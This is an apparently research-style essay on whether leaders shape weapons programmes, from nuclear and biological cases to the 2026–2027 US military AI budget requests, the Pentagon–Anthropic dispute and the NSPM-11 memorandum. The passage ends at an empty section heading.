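*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) provides the closest quantitative evidence on weapons programmes. It covers 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, of whom 41, in 16 countries, tried to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz classed leaders as former rebels if, before taking office, they had taken part in efforts to overthrow a government. They expected such leaders to value national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and tolerate risk. Charles de Gaulle, who had resisted France's wartime government, later insisted that France needed its own bomb.

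In the study's main model, a former rebel has about a 25% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against about 4% for another leader in the same circumstances. These figures are for leaders who have just taken office, when programmes are most likely to begin. The raw rates are lower, but the gap remains. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.4% of their years in power, compared with 2.2% for other leaders.

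Countries recovering from civil war might be more likely both to choose rebels as leaders and to want the bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore accounted for recent civil wars, coups and how democratic each country was. They also compared leaders within the same country, and leaders in similar countries. The difference between rebels and other leaders remained each time. It also remained when they counted only the start of a programme, which matters because many leaders inherited one. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 41 leaders, most of whom held office only briefly. In Britain, Labour's Clement Attlee inherited work on the bomb from the Conservative Winston Churchill in 1945 and handed it back to him in 1951.

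India's case shows that statistics on leaders' backgrounds can obscure other causes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz identify Lal Bahadur Shastri, one of three men who led the country in 1964, as the leader who began its nuclear explosives programme. Shastri counts as a former rebel because he took part in the independence movement, but so does Jawaharlal Nehru, who had governed for 17 years without pursuing the bomb. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, a few months after Shastri took over. The test explains the timing better than Shastri's background does, and Nehru might have responded in the same way.

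Other experiences also seem to affect how leaders use force. *The Experiences That Matter I*, a chapter of Horowitz, Stam and Ellis's book *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), examines leaders' military service, rebel activity, age and education. *What motivates leaders to go to war* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) explains that leaders who served in the military without seeing combat tend to take more risks, perhaps because they know military force but have never faced death in battle. Kaiser Wilhelm II fits this pattern, though Jimmy Carter does not. In the earlier research behind this finding, such service raised the yearly chance that a leader would start a militarized dispute by 55%. The result held among leaders who took over routinely after a predecessor's natural death, so it probably isn't explained only by countries choosing soldiers as leaders when they expect conflict.

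### Why autocrats have more effect

Serwer (2016) notes in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of the same book, that leaders' personal attributes often matter more in autocracies than in democracies. The usual explanation is that legislatures, courts and elections constrain democratic leaders. In the 2005 study of deaths in office, Jones and Olken found strong effects in autocracies without political parties and none in those with parties. Their samples were small, at nine and 15 deaths, but the pattern fits the explanation. It also means that knowing a country is an autocracy isn't enough to predict how much its leader can change, because a ruling party may be able to restrain the leader, or the leader may control the party.

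Weapons programmes can escape some of the usual democratic limits. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that nuclear programmes are among the most secret government activities and give leaders unusual freedom to decide, even in democracies. Truman learned the full extent of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, only after he became president, and few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The difference between autocracies and democracies may therefore be smaller for secret weapons than for economic growth.

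### Kennedy and the missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he kept the evidence secret.

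Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had.

Kennedy expanded the American force anyway. In March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and to double the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based missile. Both programmes had begun under Eisenhower. Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minutemen, while some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. McNamara, who had to satisfy both the Air Force and Congress, eventually settled on 1,000.

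The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been boasting about intercontinental missiles he didn't have. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage. He withdrew them under American pressure, and the Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles so quickly that it overtook the United States around 1970.

It's hard to say how much of the build-up was Kennedy's doing. The fear that helped him win would have pushed any president toward a larger force, and his opponent, Richard Nixon, had also endorsed higher defence spending during the campaign. It's clearer that an exaggerated estimate started the build-up and that a better estimate less than a year later didn't stop it. By then the Air Force and Congress had plans that no longer depended on the missile gap.

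### Nixon and biological weapons

When Nixon became president in 1969, the United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. The year before, thousands of sheep had died in Utah after the Army tested nerve agent nearby, and members of Congress were asking about both chemical and biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, wanted a review, and the White House ordered one in May.

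Military leaders hoped to keep the ability to use biological weapons. Other officials and scientific advisers replied that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defence. He renounced toxins as well a few months later.

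The Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973, and cancer researchers took over part of its main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. But in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that people at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order.

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme, partly through an officially civilian organization called Biopreparat. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

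Nixon's decision is good evidence that a president can matter, since Lyndon Johnson had overseen the same programme without ending it. But many of Nixon's advisers considered the weapon nearly useless, so the case is weaker evidence on whether a president would give up something the armed forces badly wanted. It also shows that a rival may not follow if it can't check that the restraint is real.

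### The programme that continued under Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon pushed for arms control much harder than his predecessors had, but the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, continued. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that Gorbachev approved a plan to expand it in 1986. Officials also prepared to hide the work from any future inspectors. How much Gorbachev knew in his first years is uncertain, but in May 1990 Lev Zaikov, a member of the ruling Politburo, sent him a memo about the programme.

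By then the British also knew about it, because Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected the previous October. Britain and the United States complained privately, partly because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev or upset other arms talks. Gorbachev denied that there was an offensive programme but agreed to visits. When British and American experts toured four sites in January 1991, their hosts kept them away from some of the work. Neither Britain nor the United States restarted its own offensive programme in response. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it.

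Gorbachev changed Soviet missile policy quickly, as a simple reading of the work on autocracies would predict for a new leader with new ideas. But the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years after he took power. If he knew about the programme and kept it, his public views were a poor guide to his decisions. If officials hid much of it from him, even a powerful leader couldn't control a secret programme whose managers wanted it to survive. In either case, outsiders who judged Soviet biological weapons policy by the change of leader would have been wrong.

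### Reagan's change of direction

Ronald Reagan raised military spending sharply after taking office in 1981 and revived the B-1 bomber, which Carter had cancelled. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to research defences against nuclear missiles. When new American missiles arrived in Western Europe that November, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. A NATO exercise the same month alarmed some Soviet officials, and Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets might sincerely fear an attack. In January 1984 he called for dialogue in a speech, 14 months before Gorbachev came to power.

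Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who had replaced Alexander Haig in 1982, wanted negotiations, while the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, resisted most concessions. The change of advisers may have made Reagan's turn to negotiations easier. Congress also stopped the rapid growth of the military budget after 1985.

Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and serious arms agreements came only under Gorbachev. In October 1986 he and Reagan discussed eliminating most or all of their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative. A few months later he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. The treaty that he and Reagan signed in December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors into each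 country.

Reagan therefore presided over both the build-up and the turn to arms control. A study that assigned him a single level of hawkishness would miss this change. The agreement also needed a partner, so the most important change of leader may have been in Moscow. American policy can shift because another country changes leaders.

### When companies build the technology

In all four cases, governments owned the weapons and were the only customers for them. Nixon could end the American biological programme because the Army ran it and there was no commercial market for its products. A similar order on AI today would stop military projects, but OpenAI and Google could keep selling to their other customers. The firms that made Minuteman missiles also wanted larger orders, but they couldn't have sold the missiles to anyone else. Presidents can still decide what the armed forces use, so Nixon's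 example is more relevant to military pressure than to the commercial race.

The findings on former rebels concern leaders who start state programmes, so they are most useful for judging whether a leader would launch a national AI project. Even then, the comparison is loose. The Manhattan Project stayed secret partly because the government built its own plants and laboratories, but a large AI project would need chips, data centres and researchers that companies already have, and taking them over would be hard to hide. There have also been too few changes of leader since advanced AI appeared to repeat the study of deaths in office.

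Past mistakes about a rival's progress are more directly relevant to AI. Satellite images could settle the argument about the missile gap because launch sites were large and easy to recognize. AI has nothing so easy to count, and in this respect it is more like biology, where one laboratory can work on both vaccines and weapons. But companies sell many of their models, so a foreign government has far better evidence about AI than the West had about Biopreparat, except for models kept for internal use.

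AI companies can also constrain leaders in ways that state weapons programmes could not. An Army laboratory had to carry out Nixon's order, but an American AI company can refuse a contract or go to court. Chinese companies are much less able to refuse their government, so a change of leader in Beijing might affect military use of AI more than one in Washington would.

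## Defence budgets and the chance that a military builds advanced AI

The first argument in the 2016 thread was that higher defence spending could lead to a military owning advanced AI. Ten years later, defence spending has risen. According to the *Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, the department's budget rose from $862 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009 billion in fiscal 2026. The department requested $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

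Nearly all of the growth in US defence spending from 2025 to 2026 came from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and used it to add about $150 billion. The regular defence budget, which normally needs support from both parties, grew by only about 1%. Party control of Congress therefore mattered at least as much as the president's wishes.

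The later steps of the argument are weaker. Most of the new money the administration wants for AI and autonomy would buy drones and computers, and the armed forces get their most advanced models from companies.

### Drones and advanced AI

The 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own section, at $13.4 billion. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* breaks this down into $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Software to help these machines work together accounts for $1.2 billion. CDO Magazine (2025) lists another $200 million for AI and automation.

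Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced the $13.4 billion through the detailed budget documents and found it scattered across hundreds of programmes, even though it had its own section in the budget. This fits the 2016 sceptic's point about layers of allocation.

The 2027 request sought to concentrate the money in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It included $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* explains that the group had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. A Republican administration was therefore asking to expand work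 that a Democratic one had started. Another president would probably also have bought more drones after seeing how Ukraine and Russia used them, but it's hard to believe that any other president would have asked for this much in one year.

Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it like this:

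| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and encouraging manufacturers to expand | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Keeping drones supplied in combat | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training people and organizing units | $4.3 billion |

Only the $4.5 billion item is mainly software, and its purpose is narrow. A drone needs a model that can recognize objects and steer, and that is small enough to run on board. Buying a hundred thousand drones doesn't bring a military much closer to a general-purpose system. Such purchases can push other countries to buy their own drones. The drone budget is therefore much better evidence of an arms race in autonomous weapons than of a military trying to build advanced AI.

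The department separately counted $58.5 billion for AI and command systems. Government-owned computing accounts for $46 billion of this. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing systems and workflows, and $2.3 billion would go to Maven, the military's AI-assisted command software, and a related network. Research into new AI methods would get $2.2 billion, or about 4% of the total. The department also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

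The same request would have cut the department's overall science and technology budget by 8%, to $25.7 billion, while raising total spending by 44%. The department attributes the cut to moving $1.5 billion away from research that was performing poorly or had little to do with defence, and to starting some projects early with reconciliation money. Even so, a leader can spend far more on defence without spending more on research.

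### What Congress did with the request

Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said officials put the drone money into reconciliation partly because that gave them more freedom over when to spend it. They also thought reconciliation suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's budget director defends White House plan for massive boost* (2026) reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, gave Congress another reason in April 2026. He said weapons makers would build new factories only if the government signed agreements lasting several years, and the government had to record the cost in the first year. Reconciliation also let Republicans approve the money without Democratic votes, provided they agreed among themselves.

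In June, Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, took a similar view. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". MeriTalk reported that the committee's own bill gave the drone group $1 billion, which covered the regular part of the request but none of the rest.

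The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into its regular spending bill. According to MeriTalk, this included an additional $3 billion for the drone group. If the $3 billion came on top of the $1 billion already requested, the group would get about 7% of what the administration wanted, but still nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. MeriTalk's breakdown of the Senate bill covers drones, missile defence, munitions and satellites, but lists no money for the AI data centres.

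Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in October to keep seeking at least $350 billion for defence through reconciliation "regardless of what happens in the midterms", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that Vought said in December that the administration wasn't considering reconciliation for the coming year, because it had been a plan for a time of "Republican-only votes". He still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles". Trump asked for the same total at the same conference, but Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military* reported that Congress was discussing about $1.1 trillion.

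A budget of $1.1 trillion would be roughly 9% larger than the 2026 total. The department could also move money between programmes. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Congress would have to accept those cuts, and its members often defend weapons made in their own states. Michael was also talking about drones, not the data centres, which have no older programme to replace and, so far, no obvious defenders in Congress.

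A budget request can affect a rival even if Congress never funds it. The department presented its computing plan as a way to "win the AI arms race", and Chinese officials could read those words in April, long before anyone knew whether Congress would fund the plan. In the 2013 race model, such a request could raise enmity without adding to the American lead.

### Government-owned computing

News reports gave three different sizes for the AI infrastructure request: $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. The department's list of budget lines reconciles them:

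| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment bought by the Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
| Operations at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks | $12.3 billion |
| Equipment bought by the same agency | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found the smallest figure, $4.2 billion, in a procurement document, on a line named after the programme, Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The $29.5 billion is in a general line for major equipment, and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported it under the name "AI Arsenal". The whole $46 billion depended on budget reconciliation.

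The money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, secure enough for highly classified work, and for their first AI chips and supercomputers. The department wanted these to replace the scattered groups of chips its offices had been buying separately. It also planned regional centres near military commands, portable units for the field and some capacity that contractors would own and run.

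The plan also mentions a "strategic training core", the part that matters most for whether a military could become a developer. Training can mean creating a model from scratch or, much more cheaply, adapting a finished model with extra data. The department seems to intend the second. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a plan to train copies of companies' models on classified data in a secure data centre. The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to American commercial models, and Fortune (2026) reported the addition of military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

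The $46 billion that the Pentagon requested would cover the cost of training a leading model. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. Developers also pay for salaries and for many experiments that lead nowhere. The request was about nine times the $5 billion or so that Epoch estimated OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments.

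The leading companies have expanded since 2024, though. In February 2026, Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion of capital investment for the year. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the whole request would buy less than a gigawatt, which the department would spread over many sites and share with the intelligence agencies. OpenAI and its partners were planning ten gigawatts for their Stargate project. The request would have made the armed forces a substantial owner of AI computing, but they would still have owned far less than the companies they buy from.

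Expertise is a bigger obstacle than chips for a military that wants to build advanced AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed in June 2026. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States government depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He reads the memorandum as an attempt to manage this dependence through contracts, testing and several competing suppliers. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the research on rebel leaders, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House's language suggests.

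Buying the computers could still matter under a later president because, although AI chips go out of date within a few years, buildings, power connections and security clearances last much longer. A president who wanted a military-built system in the 2030s could start sooner if the data centres already existed, whatever their original purpose. This is probably the strongest way the 2027 request could have made the military more likely to build advanced AI, but Congress seemed less interested in funding it than any other part of the request.

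### Four ways a military could become the builder

Armed forces could set up their own laboratory, pay companies for a national project, compel a company to do the work, or take companies over. The obstacles differ a lot:

| Route | What it needs | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Its own laboratory | Expert researchers, chips and years of steady money | Congress, and researchers who could work elsewhere |
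| A commissioned project | A very large contract, and companies that share their methods | Congress and the companies |
| The Defense Production Act | A presidential order that survives in court | The president and judges, while Congress keeps the Act in force |
| Nationalization | A new law and compensation for owners | Congress and the president, with courts likely to review it |

#### Its own laboratory

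In early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms while using the company's models in military operations in Iran, which gave it a good reason to build its own model. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was working to develop alternatives. But the alternatives it was exploring were other companies' models, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, and the engineers' job was to get such models running on government-owned systems.

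When the department lost confidence in one supplier, it signed up more. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy AI on the department's classified networks.

Recruitment helps to explain this. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. A government laboratory run by a contractor, as Los Alamos is, could pay more than the civil service but far less than Meta. The administration also doesn't appear to want such a laboratory. In December 2026 Hegseth asked Congress for money to "empower American companies to leapfrog in superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Of the four routes, this one looks the least likely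 in the United States.

#### A commissioned project

The "Manhattan Project-like program" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for was closer to a huge purchase than to a state laboratory. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, so that manufacturers would fill those orders first.

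The commission published the proposal in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's second election victory. Congressional leaders of both parties choose the commission's members. The proposal therefore owed more to worry about China than to Trump, although his victory may have made its adoption easier to imagine.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. The Pentagon requested more than that for AI infrastructure, so the price wouldn't rule out a modern version. It would be harder to persuade rival companies to pool methods that they guard from each other and could profit from on their own. The Manhattan Project didn't have this problem because no company was selling atomic bombs in 1942.

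Critics, including Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*, focused on how China would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a project large enough to matter would be too conspicuous to keep secret, and that an American attempt to dominate through superintelligence would provoke Chinese countermeasures. They expected states to deter one another through the ability to sabotage a rival's most threatening projects. Their objection carries more weight because Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, whose company sold AI services to the Pentagon, did not oppose military AI.

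Other informed people expect a government project or would welcome one. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials wouldn't leave superintelligence to a start-up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Altman has an interest in whether this happens, but he also talks to the officials who would have to start such a project.

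The nearest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, with companies as partners. Trump could start it alone because the laboratories already existed. The department is civilian, though it also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the mission's purpose is to speed up science, not to build a general-purpose system for the armed forces.

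Counting the AGI projects with military connections once gave a rough idea of how common military involvement was, but it would be much less informative now. In 2017 the researcher Seth Baum found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries, mostly at companies and universities, and few had military connections. Military ties have since spread quickly among developers, though no armed force has taken over development. OpenAI and Google would both count as having military connections because they've signed agreements for classified work, yet both still build their systems mainly for other customers.

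#### Compulsion

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the demands that the government could make, from the easiest to defend in court to the hardest:

1. It can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders for an existing product. Agencies do this regularly.
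2. It might force a company to sell that product without its usual restrictions. The government would say that only the terms of sale had changed, and the company would say that an unrestricted version was a product it didn't offer. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the Act slightly favours the government.
3. It might order the company to retrain the model. This looks much more like demanding a new product, and regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply.

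Only an order to retrain a model would come close to making the military a builder of advanced AI. The government could argue that the Defense Production Act allows such an order because its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. A company could reply that Congress never clearly authorized this, and that forcing it to change a model's values violates its freedom of speech. No court has settled these questions. In AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, said that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

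Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act in ordinary ways. Clinton and George W. Bush used it to keep electricity and gas flowing to California, and Trump and Biden used it for medical supplies during the pandemic. Trump and Biden differed more on AI. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied only on the Act's power to gather information, and Republicans criticized even that as overreach. The Trump administration later threatened to use the Act's much stronger power to compel companies. The change of president clearly affected how far the government was willing to go under the same law.

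But the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. When Trump invoked the Act for munitions a few months later, he used the part that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work without a court ruling on it if the company gives in. That is a reason to expect more threats than orders, and threats are more likely to give a military control over a finished model than to make the military a developer. An order to retrain a model would also depend on the company's researchers, who could resign.

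#### Nationalization

A president probably can't nationalize an AI company without Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman needed congressional authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI, one of several leading developers, at $500 billion in October 2025, more than ten times the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request.

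Government ownership of stakes in AI companies has unusual support across party lines. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of large AI companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he and Sanders weren't far apart on economics (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*), and his administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI suggested that it and its main competitors each give the government a 5% stake, which would need approval from Congress (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

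None of these plans would put the armed forces in charge. Sanders wants a public wealth fund to hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and later finance services such as health care and housing. The fund would also give the public a say in how the technology develops, so under some governments it could restrain military work. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for taking the companies outright, partly because he sees them embedding themselves in the security state. A left-wing government that nationalized AI for that reason would be trying to reduce military influence.

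Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that nationalization would follow if they put office workers out of jobs and also refused to help the military. The warning suits Palantir's business, since the company sells to the military, but angry voters and frustrated generals could plausibly form such a coalition. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes public control of any kind and describes the calls for it as a familiar reaction to each new information technology.

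Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure of AI companies is unlikely in most democracies. He argues that nationalization has already begun gradually, through equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes. This is a loose use of the word, since a government with 5% of the shares and no vote can't decide what a company builds. But policy has moved in the direction he describes, and a later president could add to those stakes without announcing a takeover.

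### The same question in China

Under Xi Jinping, China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025. There was no visible jump like the one Trump requested, though many foreign analysts think the published figure leaves out a good deal of spending.

Xi has long tried to connect civilian technology with the armed forces. He made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a commission to direct it in 2017. A law from that year also requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 of the Chinese military's AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes remained important suppliers, but many of the firms that won repeated contracts were newer and had no reported state ownership.

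The Chinese military also adapts general-purpose models built by others. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had made a military chatbot from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released openly. Adapting a model in this way takes far less money and computing power than training a leading model from scratch.

Xi would face fewer obstacles than an American president if he wanted the army to build advanced AI, since he needs no opposition votes for the money and Chinese companies can do little to refuse. Yet companies such as Alibaba, not the army, produce China's best-known models. Both countries' armed forces have ended up buying AI from companies, even though the United States has changed leaders repeatedly and China hasn't. The most likely reason is that companies in both countries already had the researchers and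 chips and were willing to sell.

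## Military terms of use and control over companies' models

Armed forces can end up controlling AI that they buy from companies. How much control they get depends on what the contract allows, what the company has trained the model to refuse, and what the government can do to a company that won't change either.

A company loses most of its control over a model once the military has its own copy. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced unusually detailed evidence of this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before approving. Anthropic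 therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy and must rely on the customer's promise to follow it.

Trained refusals are different because they are part of every copy of the model. A government that can dictate the contract and get a model without the refusals it dislikes controls the finished system almost as fully as if it had built it, though it still needs the company for the next model.

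### Biden's memorandum and Trump's replacement

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, two weeks before the 2024 election. Most of its limits on use were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

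| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine listed uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Voluntary civilian tests before public release, classified tests by security agencies, and tests by each agency of what it uses | Tests of what agencies use, with methods from the Department of War and the intelligence director |
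| Accountability | Clear human accountability, plus a written risk assessment for each high-impact use | Commanders and agency heads responsible at every level |
| Companies that restrict use | No penalty | Agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year |
| Vendors disabling or altering a system in use | No specific ban | Agencies must ensure that no company can do this without government approval |
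| Autonomous weapons | Left to an existing Pentagon directive | Pentagon must update the directive within 90 days |

Some of Biden's nine prohibitions only repeated existing law, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others went further, barring agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight, and from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law, since an agency's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

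Biden's framework didn't prohibit mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow. It barred agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, which is much narrower than a ban on mass surveillance, and it had no rule of its own on autonomous weapons.

The purpose of testing also changed in part. NSM-25 directed the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. These tests would cover dangers to the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests alongside them. NSPM-11 mostly concerns whether a system works reliably and securely for the people using it. Trump addressed checks before public release in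 a separate order the same month.

Accountability requirements became less detailed under Trump. Under Biden, an agency had to assess the risks of a high-impact use, test the system in realistic conditions, and abandon it if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks. Where practicable, someone who hadn't worked on the system had to evaluate it. NSPM-11 keeps human responsibility but leaves the procedures to a new policy, due within 90 days, and a classified annex. Either could restore some of the requirements Trump removed.

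Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement of NSM-25 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That fairly describes the change in emphasis, but NSM-25 was also meant to speed up adoption. It warned that the country would lose ground to competitors if the government moved too slowly, and it ordered simpler procurement to give agencies more choice of suppliers. Trump kept the efforts to recruit AI experts and build secure computing facilities, and his memorandum still provides for research into keeping AI systems controllable, if Congress funds it.

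The main break from earlier policy is in how the government treats companies. No army wants a supplier that can switch off its software in a war, so some rule against this was likely under any president. But NSPM-11 bars companies from having the capability to "prevent use of" a system, which officials could read to cover a contractual limit or a trained refusal as well as a hidden off switch. Under this rule, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a fielded model would have to persuade the government to withdraw it.

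### "Any lawful use"

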